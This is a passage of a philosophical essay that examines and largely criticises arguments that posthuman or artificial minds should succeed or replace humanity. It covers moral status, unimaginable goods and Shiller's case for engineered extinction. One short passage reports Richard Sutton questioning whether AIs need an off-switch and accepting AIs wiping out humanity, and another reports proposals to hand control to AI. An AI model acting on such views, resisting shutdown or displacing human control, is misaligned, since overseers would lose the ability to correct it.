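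In one of his strange examples, beings who shared their thoughts directly might lose the use of language, and with it the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. In another, beings might have experiences but no sense of self, and so be unable to experience themselves as having a life that could go well or badly. The second example is a problem for the move from step 2 to step 3, because even if such a being had a state of great intrinsic value, it would be unclear whether anybody was better off for it.

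Roden's argument begins with a dilemma he calls the "posthuman impasse". Since our technology might lead to posthumans, we have a duty to assess that outcome, so we can aim for the good versions or at least avoid the bad ones. But posthumans might be too different for us to assess, and ignoring them would be irresponsible.

Roden replies that the difficulty is temporary. He expects disconnections to be "diachronically emergent", which means that nobody can predict the outcome of the process that produces them without letting it run. He compares this to Frege's and Boole's work on formal logic in the nineteenth century, which eventually led to programming languages. No forecaster of the time could have predicted how those would affect the world. Once posthumans exist, we could study them and predict what others of the same type would be like. Some beings might even be able to think in both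 human and posthuman ways and interpret between the two. He concludes that if we have an interest in assessing posthumans, we also have an interest in making them or becoming them.

This inference is too quick. We have an interest in knowing how many people a new virus would kill, but that doesn't give us an interest in releasing it. Roden based the duty to assess posthumans on the aim of getting good outcomes and avoiding bad ones. An assessment that can begin only after the outcome has arrived comes too late to serve that aim.

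The assessment could still help with later cases, which would be a reason to make a few posthumans under close supervision if that were possible. On Roden's definition it isn't, because a being that lives in a laboratory and relies on people to maintain it hasn't disconnected. Only beings that no longer need us could fully answer his question, and we might have no way of undoing what we had made. He does allow that disconnection could come by degrees. We might learn something from partial cases, though if he is right about emergence, we may not be able to predict from them what would happen next.

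Another way to meet the duty would be to avoid making posthumans, since there would then be nothing to check. Roden answers that we can't reliably avoid making them because we don't know which technologies lead to them. He makes a similar point about the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially very harmful. He says the strictest version would forbid almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up, since that also has uncertain effects. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm before we take precautions, but he thinks this evidence won't be available until we are on the verge of a disconnection.

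Even if all of this is right, it supports approaching a posthuman transition and studying it closely, but not going through with it. Roden also points out that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. But if nobody can assess posthumans yet, nobody can assume the posthuman world would be better, either.

### Whether an unknown can be a reason

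Vaccari starts from much the same ignorance and concludes that posthumanity should carry no weight in the ethics of enhancement, because an unknown can't be a reason. He argues that you can accept something for reasons only if you can understand them. You can sensibly agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because you know that it's safe and that you enjoy taking risks. We have no comparable description of posthumanity. It would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different values, so those who endorse it can't say what they are endorsing.

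The claim that goods nobody can imagine give us no reasons now is too strong. If a sealed envelope has a one in a hundred chance of containing a large cheque, that known chance gives you a reason to open it, even though you don't know what's inside. Bostrom's appeal to a "serious possibility" of something precious has the same form. But Vaccari is right that the case for posthumanity is missing something. You know the envelope's odds and that money is useful, whereas we don't know the odds of a precious posthuman state and can't say what it would be.

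Vaccari also doubts that greater capacities reliably make lives better. In one of his examples, taken from a book on the ethics of genetics, Cynthia has exceptional empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but she uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees. His other example is a mathematical genius who is depressed and has ruined the lives of everyone around him. A posthuman could likewise have a magnificent new emotion and still lead a bad life.

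Agar also doesn't think that Bostrom's picture of a vast space of possible lives shows which ones we should pursue. Gills, wings, or eyes that could see the whole electromagnetic spectrum would all take us outside the human region of that space, and the picture gives us no reason to prefer one of these to another. To show that lives outside the human region would be better, Bostrom needs a separate account of what makes some experiences better than others, and Agar doubts that he can provide one.

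Søren Holm, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, is nearly as pessimistic. In *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016), he concludes that assessing whether a posthuman future would be desirable is "close to impossible". If he is right, that also undermines confident opposition to enhancement. Vaccari accepts this consequence, saying that an appalling posthuman future is no better a reason against enhancement than a wonderful one is a reason for it.

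### Unimaginably bad states

A further objection, from symmetry, is that the worst posthuman lives might be as far below human life as the best are above it. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. New neural machinery that allowed a new kind of joy could also allow a new kind of torment. A future might also go wrong by becoming empty. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms while the kinds of being we care about gradually disappear.

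Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the balance between good and bad. Let an ordinary human life be worth 1. Suppose that a new kind of life has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 1% chance of being worth minus 1,000, and is otherwise worth 1, the same as ours. To get its expected value, we multiply each value by its chance and add up the results:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × 1 = 10 − 10 + 0.98 = 0.98

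The new kind of life comes out slightly worse than a human one. The next table shows what happens if we change the chance of the very good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point and adjust the chance of the neutral outcome to match.

| Chance of 1,000 | Chance of −1,000 | Chance of 1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1% | 98.1% | about −0.02 |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.98 |
| 1.1% | 1% | 97.9% | about 1.98 |

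The new life is worth almost twice as much as a human one if the very good outcome has a 1.1% chance, but slightly worse than nothing if the chance is 0.9%. It exactly matches a human life when the chance of the very good outcome exceeds the chance of the very bad one by only about two in 100,000. Nobody has measured either chance or knows how to measure them with anything close to that precision.

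The sizes of the outcomes matter just as much. If the worst state were worth −2,000, the expected value in the middle row would fall to about −9. Few people would accept an hour of the worst pain in return for an hour of the greatest joy, which is some reason to suspect that the worst states are further from neutral than the best ones. But this may be an accident of evolution. A serious injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, and no single meal or mating can do as much good. Someone designing a mind from scratch might not have to copy that imbalance, so human pain and pleasure aren't a safe guide here.

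If the unknown goods and evils cancel out, we should decide on the basis of what we know. Suppose posthumans would at least be healthier and live longer, so that the neutral outcome is worth 1.5 instead of 1. The expected value is then 0.98 × 1.5, or 1.47, and the posthuman life is the better choice. But it is better because of health and long life, which people already understand and might get without any new kind of mental state.

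It isn't clear that we may cancel the unknowns. Not knowing two chances is different from knowing that they are equal. If we have no idea how they compare, we can't put any numbers in the table, and we can't use the unknown states to decide what to do.

### Steering and turning back

A transhumanist could fairly object that this treats posthuman minds as if they had to be picked at random. Designers can choose what to build and abandon designs that lead to suffering. People who can control their own mental states will also tend to move away from misery. If such control works even slightly, good outcomes will be more likely than bad ones, and given the numbers above, a very slight advantage is enough.

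Bostrom recommends this kind of steering. He says we may need to explore posthuman life carefully and incrementally to learn which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up. The letter writer in his story similarly warns that all human emotions have a function, so people who carelessly remove suffering may damage something they need. The letter writer advises them to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well.

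Being able to turn back would help even more than steering. In the middle row of the table, suppose that anyone who landed in the terrible state could leave after a thousandth of a lifetime and become human again. Their time in that state would be worth about −1 instead of −1,000, and the rest of an ordinary human life would roughly make up for it. The whole outcome would then be worth about 0, which raises the expected value from 0.98 to about 10.98. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it matters so much whether a change is reversible.

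Exploring in small steps would also give us some of the judges that Mill's test needs. Someone who gained one new capacity and kept all the old ones could compare life with and without it. Someone who then gained another could do the same for the next stage, and so on.

The weakness of such a series is that each step may change what people want as well as what they can feel. Every judge might approve of the latest step even if the series ends somewhere the first person would have hated. A man who drinks a little more every year can feel each year that the amount is about right. It would help if some people stayed as they were and kept watch. They couldn't share the new states, but they could see whether the others still kept their promises and looked after their children.

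Turning back may also be harder than it sounds. If the procedure makes people love their new state, they will refuse to leave it, whether or not it is good for them. They could agree in advance that doctors would reverse the procedure after a month, whatever they said by then. But if having an experience takes special neural machinery, remembering what it was like may take the same machinery. A woman who had been changed back might find a note in her own handwriting saying that this had been the best month of her life, and have no idea what she had meant. The note would still have some value, because we currently have no testimony from anyone who has been in such a state.

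These are mostly problems about how to explore, and a cautious person could accept them all and still favour trying. But proceeding in small steps and turning back both require people who start from human life and could return to it, which would be impossible if successors had already replaced humanity. A successionist could wait to propose replacing humans until the explorers had reported. By then some people would know what the new states were like, and the case for replacement would have to be based on what they had found.

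## Whether minds with new capacities would have higher moral standing

According to Step 3, beings with better mental states live better lives than humans do, or count for more. But someone can have a better life without counting for more. Suppose Ada has been cheerful since childhood and her sister Ruth has always been gloomy. Ada's life probably goes better for her. But if a fire traps them both and a firefighter can reach only one, he shouldn't choose Ada on the grounds that she enjoys life more. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers people whose joys and sorrows are all very faint, and he calls the view that such people matter much less than others "obviously false, and indeed monstrous".

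Having a better life can weaken someone's claim to a benefit. Suppose you can give a seaside holiday to one of two sisters, who would enjoy it equally. If Ruth is the gloomier sister, that is a reason to give it to her. Similarly, if posthumans had wonderful lives and the same moral standing as us, humans might have priority when both would benefit equally. So a successionist who argues that posthumans would have better experiences needs a further argument to show that they would count for more.

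### Routes to a higher standing

Most philosophers think that humans already have the highest moral standing there is. Eric Schwitzgebel questions this in *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) and describes three ways another being might rank above us. It might have far more of something that gives humans their standing, such as the ability to feel or to reason. It might have an unknown property, which he calls Z, that humans don't have and can't conceive of. Or it might be impossible to count as a single individual.

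Minds that nobody can count are the case least related to unimaginable mental states. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and merge again. If it splits just before a ship sinks, does it have a claim to one place in the lifeboat or to a hundred? He thinks there may be no determinate answer, and that we might treat the monster as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others.

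Such a being could rightly get more weight than one human even if none of its copies thought or felt anything that a human couldn't, just as a crowd of humans gets more weight than one human. But Step 3 depends on the claim that a mind counts for more because of the states it can have.

### More of what already counts

A being might instead have vastly more of a capacity we share. Philosophers disagree about which capacities give humans their moral standing. Classical utilitarians point to the capacity for pleasure and pain, Kantians to the ability to reason about what one ought to do, and others to the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. On any of these views, a being with much more of the relevant capacity might seem to count for more.

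Schwitzgebel points out that we don't give people extra moral consideration for having stormy emotions or being more rational. He suggests that there may be a good-enough level at which everyone has full moral standing. A superhuman mind might then have the same standing as us, however far above that level it was.

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the best-known defence of the view that enhanced people would not have higher moral standing. He argues that to be a person is to have a certain capacity, either for practical reasoning or for holding others to account and answering to them in turn. On his account, everyone with this capacity has the same standing, however well they use it, and enhancing a person only gives that person more of it. Enhancement would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher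 standing. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, compares this standing to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights.

Critics have mostly disputed the second premise. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, borrows the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral standing, whereas beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the levels of a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal but get the same lessons, and a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. If the differences between human beings are only moderate, all persons can have equal standing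 and there can still be beings with higher standing.

This shows that human equality is compatible with higher standing, but not that the threshold is weak. Neiders notes that some capacities seem to allow only one threshold. For example, if a person is a being that can have desires about its own desires, getting better at this doesn't seem to turn anyone into a different kind of being. Whether practical reasoning works the same way is an open question.

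David DeGrazia, another American philosopher, tries to describe beings who would belong in the higher class. In 2145 they speak ten or twelve languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it, and treat weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They might say that we are too unreliable to count as accountable. We could protest that we are somewhat accountable, but so is a well-trained dog that knows not to bite the family's friends, and most people don't think this gives it the standing of a person. DeGrazia concludes that these beings would be about as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals. He tentatively prefers to drop the ranks and say that all beings who can feel have equal standing, though their interests differ.

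Buchanan replied that dogs aren't accountable for reasons even to a slight degree, so they set no precedent for ranking beings by how accountable they are. He also argued that if every increase in accountability raises standing, there will be endless ranks, even among humans, and that if only a large increase does, DeGrazia must explain where the line falls. Endless ranks would be hard to accept, but the lack of an exact line seems tolerable. Nobody can say exactly when a growing child becomes accountable either, and we don't infer that children never do.

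*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* addresses a related worry, that any exact threshold is arbitrary because beings just above and below it differ so little. It argues that thresholds mark moderate shifts in moral standing, not radical ones. If so, a being who crossed a further threshold might rank only moderately above us.

Buchanan also regards persons as inviolable, which means roughly that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater good. It is hard to see how any being could have a higher standing than that. Jeff McMahan, whose answer Agar adopts, says that inviolability comes in degrees. It would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if this were the only way to save a nearby town. So saving some number of lives can justify killing an innocent person, and a being would have a higher standing than ours if saving that many humans did not justify killing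 it. This makes the idea of a post-person coherent, but we still need a reason to think anything could be one.

### Agar's induction

Agar thinks higher standing is likely as well as possible. We already know of three levels, since rocks have no standing, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. He also argues that practical reasoning can improve without limit. Knowledge of English has a maximum, because nobody can know more English than all its speakers put together. Mathematics has no such maximum, and he thinks reasoning is more like mathematics. Since three levels fall within the small range of minds we know, it would be surprising if the endless range above us contained no more. He considers this stronger than the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because it exists on Earth, which generalises from a single case.

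The evidence for a higher level of moral standing is weaker than it looks, because rocks have no minds and the minds we know provide only two levels. If Buchanan is right, the step between those two matters because persons can give and ask for reasons. This could be a threshold that a mind crosses only once, like the one David Deutsch sees in the ability to explain things. Agar's argument would also support levels beyond the next one, since four levels would be better evidence for a fifth than three are for a fourth.

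### Standing that comes in degrees

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral standing depends on how developed a being's psychological capacities are, with no single decisive threshold. A dog's interests therefore count less than a person's, and a simpler animal's count even less. On this view, a being with far greater capacities than ours could have higher standing than we do.

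One of Kagan's arguments starts from equality. Many people think we should give some priority to those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains much less value than a human life, so if mice counted as much as people, we should apparently be devoting huge resources to making them better off. Kagan finds this hard to believe, and thinks we can avoid this conclusion by accepting that mice have lower moral standing.

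We can apply his argument upwards, to posthumans. Suppose a human life is worth 100 to the person living it, and a posthuman life is worth 1,000. If the two have equal standing, the human is worse off and has the stronger claim to help. One way to allow for differences in standing is to divide the value of each life by the standing of whoever lives it. If the posthuman has ten times our standing, its adjusted value is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100, and the claims are equal. If it has twenty times our standing, its adjusted value is 50, and it has the stronger claim even though its life is ten times better. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two halves of step 3 can have opposite effects, since better lives weaken the posthumans' claim while higher standing strengthens it.

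Humans also differ in their capacities, so Kagan's view seems to imply that some people have higher moral standing than others. He answers that a morality people can actually use will have only a few broad levels of standing, with ordinary people all on the same one. This keeps human equality in practice but makes it partly a matter of convenience, and many people think it has a deeper basis.

New capacities could also lower a being's moral standing. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* holds that radically enhanced beings would have lower standing than we do. One reason to think so is that moral standing serves partly to protect beings from harm, and a being that could switch off its own pain might need less protection. It wouldn't follow, though, that such a being deserves less protection.

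### Property Z

Even a strong threshold only stops a being from gaining higher standing by having more of the same capacity. Neiders points out that a being might have some capacity unrelated to personhood that raises its standing above ours, a possibility Agar doesn't discuss. Similarly, a driving licence gives all its holders the same right to drive without entitling any of them to fly a plane.

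Schwitzgebel compares us with sea turtles. Perhaps a turtle deserves some moral consideration because it has the ability to feel pleasure and pain (X), but less than we do because it lacks the ability to think about ethical norms and follow them (Y). Humans have both X and Y, and another being might also have a further property, Z, that ranks it above us. As with Bostrom's chimpanzees, our failure to notice that we lack Z is no evidence that we don't lack it. Schwitzgebel claims only that he isn't sure such a property is impossible in principle.

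Anyone who thinks moral standing has just one ground can deny that a new capacity, Z, would be a further ground. If only pleasure and pain matter, Z makes a difference only if it is a capacity for some kind of pleasure or pain, or if it affects how much of them a being can feel. A Kantian can argue the same way about practical reasoning.

But this argument is only as convincing as the case that moral standing has a single ground. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", more extreme than the ones in *Star Trek*, who consciously see, think and act, and have goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. If he is right, pleasure and pain can't be the only ground of standing. Treating practical reasoning as the only ground has a similar problem, since newborn babies can't reason about their duties and few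 people conclude that they have no standing.

Basing moral standing on a single ground also protects our standing less than it seems to. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, begins with theories that base standing on interests. Some utilitarians already separate persons from many animals because persons can want to go on living. Telepathy, a life of hundreds of centuries or unimaginable pleasures would likewise give posthumans interests that we don't have, and Sparrow thinks this would probably create a new threshold above us. Kantian theories face the same problem. We don't treat children as full persons although they can reason to some extent, and beings who lived for 100,000 years might think that we can't hold on to a thought long enough to reason properly. In each case, the new capacity raises standing through a ground that the theory already accepts, so Z isn't needed.

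Pluralists, who think that standing has several grounds, find Z harder to exclude. A pluralist's list might include the abilities to feel, to follow moral norms and to love someone. Each is on the list because people noticed, in themselves or in animals they knew, that it seemed to matter. A list made this way could easily be incomplete. Chemists in the 1860s knew of about sixty elements, which they had found one by one. Mendeleev's periodic table then gave them a principle for spotting gaps, but the noble gases, a whole family of elements, still surprised them in the 1890s.

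A pluralist could look for a similar principle, some feature that all the known grounds share and that explains why they matter, and then ask whether an unknown property might have it too. But if the shared feature is what matters, she has come close to accepting a single ground. If she finds no such feature, she has no reason to think that humans know all the grounds.

None of this is a reason to believe that Z exists. Even if some unknown property does matter morally, it might not raise anyone's standing. Adults can refuse medical treatment and babies can't, so a doctor has a duty to respect an adult's refusal and no matching duty to a baby. But few people think this makes an adult's life count for more than a baby's. Z might likewise create new ways to wrong the beings who had it, without giving them priority over us.

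Schwitzgebel's comparison also assumes that each being keeps what the lower ones have. A successor might have Z but be unable to follow moral norms, or might feel nothing. A pluralist would then have to weigh an unknown property against some of the things that matter most in human life, and pluralism provides no method for doing that.

Buchanan complains that nobody has described what a higher threshold of moral standing would be. Agar's reply is about improved reasoning, but it also applies well to Z. He argues that people who really understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic, can work through the key steps themselves. Similarly, if we really understood the reasoning that makes someone a post-person, we could do it ourselves, however badly, and would already be post-persons. So if higher standing exists, we should expect to be unable to describe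 it. But Agar admits that we would also be unable to describe it if it didn't exist.

Agar therefore suggests deferring to minds better than ours, as students of mathematics defer to better mathematicians. He believes that 0.999… equals 1 because he trusts people who know more than he does, although it still seems absurd to him. But unlike mathematicians, post-persons who told us that they deserved priority would have a lot to gain, and on Agar's own account we could never check their reasons, as a student can learn to check the mathematics. He says we should defer only to those who are sincere, but that isn't much of a safeguard, because people who rank humans above all other animals are usually sincere too.

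### Whether Z would have to be a form of consciousness

Z need not be a feeling. Shepherd's *Non-human moral status* surveys the possible views about consciousness and moral standing, and three of them differ on what Z could be. If only consciousness contributes to standing, Z must be a new form of consciousness or something that makes experience richer. If a being must be conscious to have standing but other things can raise its standing, Z could be an unconscious property of a conscious being. If even unconscious minds can have standing, a being could have Z without having any experiences.

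Chalmers tests these views with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are as much like us as possible but have no consciousness. If he had to choose whether a trolley hit one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. He is much less sure when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, because he can't rule out that zombies matter.

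Shepherd doubts that imagining zombies can tell us much. We learn what is valuable in our own minds by introspection, which reveals only what is conscious. If something unconscious also mattered for its own sake, we wouldn't discover it this way. He imagines a creature with no consciousness that carries out long-term plans, raises its young and forms relationships, or does something very like them. He leans towards thinking it would deserve protection.

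If he is right, we can't dismiss an unconscious Z just because it seems worthless to us. But an unconscious Z would help the argument for successors little, because steps 1 and 2 are about states that nobody can imagine having and that would be better to have than ours. If there is nothing it is like to have Z, those steps don't support it, and a successionist would need another reason to believe in Z.

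If Z *is* a form of consciousness, ordinary differences between people suggest that it would have to be a very unusual one to raise moral standing. Someone blind from birth lacks a whole mental kind, colour vision, but has the same standing as a sighted person. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. Her standing is no lower than anyone else's. So gaining a new kind of experience doesn't usually raise a person's standing, even when it greatly changes what their life is like.

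A defender of Z could reply that all humans have the same moral standing for some other reason, such as belonging to humanity, so differences among us prove little about other minds. If so, human life also contains no example of a new kind of experience raising someone's standing.

### Priority in a conflict of interests

If post-persons are possible after all, their interests would take priority over similar interests of ours when the two conflicted. For example, if a hospital had only one dose of a life-saving drug, and a person and a post-person needed it equally, the post-person should get it.

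Agar expects the priority to go much further. Persons may sacrifice other persons only in a "supreme emergency", when it would save a very large number of lives. But we sacrifice beings of lower standing merely for some benefit, as when researchers do lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might similarly be entitled to experiment on us. We probably wouldn't get much of the benefit, either. Monkeys have helped researchers to study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would treat a monkey with an expensive new therapy while human patients were still waiting.

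Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons. He assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved, so we could complain only about the people who made them. They would be "morally needy" because their needs would come before ours, and we can avoid creating those needs by not creating post-persons. Sparrow agrees with the conclusion but thinks the danger is greater. Humans treat animals far worse than any difference in standing could justify, and post-persons might do the same to us.

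Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in Agar's comparison with monkeys. Humans have made monkeys worse off partly by mistreating them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. We should therefore compare ourselves with animals in a world where humans always treated them justly, and it isn't clear that those animals would be worse off than if humans had never existed.

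Douglas adds that creating post-persons might be justified even if humans ended up worse off. He imagines a God-like observer looking at a world with all of our world's animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it isn't obvious that the observer would be wrong to add them. Post-persons might have even more fulfilling lives than ours, which could give us a reason to create them that outweighs the harm to us.

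But this reason comes from how good their lives would be, which is the first half of step 3. Douglas does mention one reason that comes from standing itself. If existing people became post-persons and remained the same individuals, they would benefit, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify. But that is a reason to transform existing people, and it doesn't extend to creating new ones. A newborn baby's needs should usually come before its parents' hobbies, but that doesn't give a childless couple a reason to have a baby. Any reason they have must come from something else, such as the life the child would have or their own wish to raise one. Likewise, higher standing would affect how we should treat new post-persons once they existed, but it wouldn't give us a reason to create them.

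## From better minds to replacing humanity

Step 4 says that a future with better minds is preferable to one without them. Since higher moral standing gives us no reason to create posthumans, this step has to rest on how good their lives would be. Step 5 adds that humans should give way. Many people accept something like step 4 but not step 5, and those who accept both don't all mean the same thing by giving way.

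### Who thinks humans should give way

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts The Trajectory, has built a series of interviews around the idea of a "worthy successor". In the episode *Martin Rees*, he describes worthy successors as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The idea was also the subject of the New York symposium that Vox reported on in May 2026. One speaker there, the former congressman Brad Carson, exclaimed that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, a view that stood out at the event but would be unremarkable in most settings.

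Faggella compares horseshoe crabs, humans and artificial minds. Hardly anyone thinks that evolution should have stopped at the horseshoe crab, since a world with nothing more advanced would have no friendship, jokes or music. If artificial minds could be as far above us as we are above the crabs, perhaps we should be glad to see them arrive too. This is a vivid way to make the case for step 4, but it doesn't support step 5, because horseshoe crabs are still here. Their kind has lived in the sea for more than 400 million years, and human life didn't need them to leave in order to be worth living. (Drug companies do catch them in large numbers and bleed them to test vaccines for contamination, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring.)

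Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the University of Alberta, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off if it did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

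Someone can agree that human DNA has no special value and still object to wiping out humanity. Nobody thinks murder is wrong because it destroys a chemical sequence. Comparing posthuman successors to children doesn't justify wiping us out either, since parents who accept that their children will outlive them haven't agreed to let their children kill them.

In Faggella's summary, the British cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. On this view, we should step aside provided that these minds are conscious, and wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be a worse tragedy than losing our species.

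Humans could hand the big decisions to AIs and go on living. Forethought, a research organisation, outlines a case for such a "handoff", on the grounds that AIs should come to make much better decisions than we do on many important subjects. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, rejects any "handover" of society to AI. They disagree about control, so a person could favour a handoff and still be appalled by step 5.

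### Shiller's argument

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a careful academic version of the case for replacement. The argument has five premises.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the faults that make human lives worse.
3. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
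4. Land, energy and materials are finite, and they would support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort, without great cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted, though he admits that many people will doubt whether an artificial mind could be conscious. He supports the second by pointing out that evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, not to be happy. As a result, we age, want things we can't have, and are cruel to people outside our own group. A designer starting from scratch could leave out these traits.

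None of these premises involves unimaginable states. Shiller's creatures fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematical theorems. He can therefore skip steps 1 and 2, and doubts about judging unknown goods don't affect his argument, because we know roughly what health and kindness are worth. But if the goods are familiar, humans might be able to get more of them too. Shiller replies that our bodies weren't made to be easy to fix, so building new lives will probably be easier than repairing ours. This engineering prediction could turn out to be false. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space, so the argument depends a good deal on premise 4.

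Shiller derives premise 3 from the principle that we shouldn't improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations. Few people reject this principle. Most of us think it would be wrong, for example, to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain. One might accept this and still say that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. But our actions now affect who will be born, so we can rarely make any particular person in the far future worse off. We can only choose which group of people will exist, and some groups would have better lives than others. A duty not to choose the worse-off group looks very much like a duty to choose the better-off one. Shiller also points out that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm and some good, so if the good counted for nothing, hardly any would be permissible.

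This is a convincing argument for giving future benefits *some* weight, but it doesn't show that they matter as much as harms do. Someone could count every harm double and still approve of most sensible policies.

Shiller leaves open how binding his conclusion is. He says that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have natural children anyway. He also says that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one premise is false. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* describes the same choice for other principles that would give human interests very low priority. Some readers will accept the result as a new Copernican revolution, and others will find it absurd enough to refute the principles.

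Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species biases us against his conclusion, much as people favour their own race or sex. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests a bias in the other direction, arguing that AI's dangers are painful to think about and that people will be drawn to any story in which our replacement is heroic or inevitable. Both may be right about these biases, but that wouldn't show whether the premises are true.

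### Better for someone, or simply better

Premise 3 depends on what makes one future better than another. On a person-affecting view, a future can be better only if it is better *for* somebody. On an impersonal view, it can be better because the lives in it go better, even if it is not better for any individual.

The two views can differ on a choice about resources. Suppose a country can either conserve its soil and forests or use them up. The choice would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two hundred years the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. If the country uses everything up, the people alive then will have hard lives that are still worth living. They can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A strict person-affecting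 view implies that the policy wrongs none of those people, which most of us find hard to believe. So we seem to have at least some impersonal reasons.

Step 5 requires that the quality of successors' lives give us a reason to create them. On a strict person-affecting view, their quality of life gives us no such reason, because successors don't exist yet and nobody will have missed out if we never make them.

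The other possibility is that coming into existence can itself be a benefit. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Jon Rueda (2022) cites R. M. Hare's view that a classical utilitarian should count the interest that possible happy people have in existing. But there is no limit to the number of possible people, so nearly all of them will have that interest unmet whatever we do. If posthumans replace us, this will include the human children who would otherwise have been born. Rueda also writes that future beings have a greater interest in being born posthuman than human. That may mislead, because a human child who is never conceived doesn't get to be a posthuman instead.

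Rueda starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He applies it to the species to get what he calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards posthuman lives that are substantially more valuable than ours. If we add the strict utilitarian's refusal to favour any species, this could become a duty to die out. He supposes that posthuman lives contain twice as much welfare as human ones. Six billion posthumans with two units each would then have 12 billion units in total, more than the 10 billion that ten billion humans would have with one unit each.

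Savulescu's principle applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway. Rueda says humanity meets this condition, because most people want it to have descendants. But most of them want *human* descendants. A couple planning to have a baby haven't agreed to bring up whatever being would have the best life, and they could reasonably object if somebody took their savings to raise a happier child elsewhere.

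Impersonal reasons can also be real without being overriding. You might think we should leave some forests standing for people who don't exist yet, but not that we should give up having grandchildren for them. The case for conservation supports the first claim, but step 5 requires the second.

### Six billion people replaced

A case from Bostrom shows what goes wrong if impersonal value is all that matters. Suppose we could either let everyone now alive go on living or kill them all, instantly and painlessly, and replace them with six billion new people who are very similar but not the same individuals. (The world had roughly six billion people when he wrote.)

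In this exchange, new people would replace everyone alive, with no suffering and nobody left to mourn. If the amount of welfare in the world were all that mattered, the exchange would make no difference, and it would be an improvement if the new people were even slightly better off. Bostrom writes that "human beings are not disposable" and says we should strongly resist the exchange because six billion people would die against their will.

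It is hard to disagree. Each of the six billion wanted to go on living, and a stranger's happiness doesn't make up for losing that life. If a doctor painlessly killed a healthy patient and grew a more cheerful one as a replacement, we would object no matter how much more cheerful the new patient was.

A successionist might reply that the new people in Bostrom's case are no better off than the old ones, whereas posthumans might have lives a thousand times better than ours. Very large benefits sometimes seem to justify terrible acts, such as sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. But the people in the town already exist and would otherwise die, while posthumans would lose nothing if we never created them. So someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still refuse to kill anyone for the sake of better minds.

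Bostrom uses the case to argue that as many humans as possible should get the chance to become posthuman. He says that for "analogous reasons" it would be worse if new posthumans merely joined the existing population, and worse still if they replaced it. The analogy is loose, because nobody would die if posthumans joined us and everyone else lived on as before. The humans who missed out could make a serious complaint of unfairness, but it isn't much like the complaint of someone about to be killed.

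### Replacement without killing

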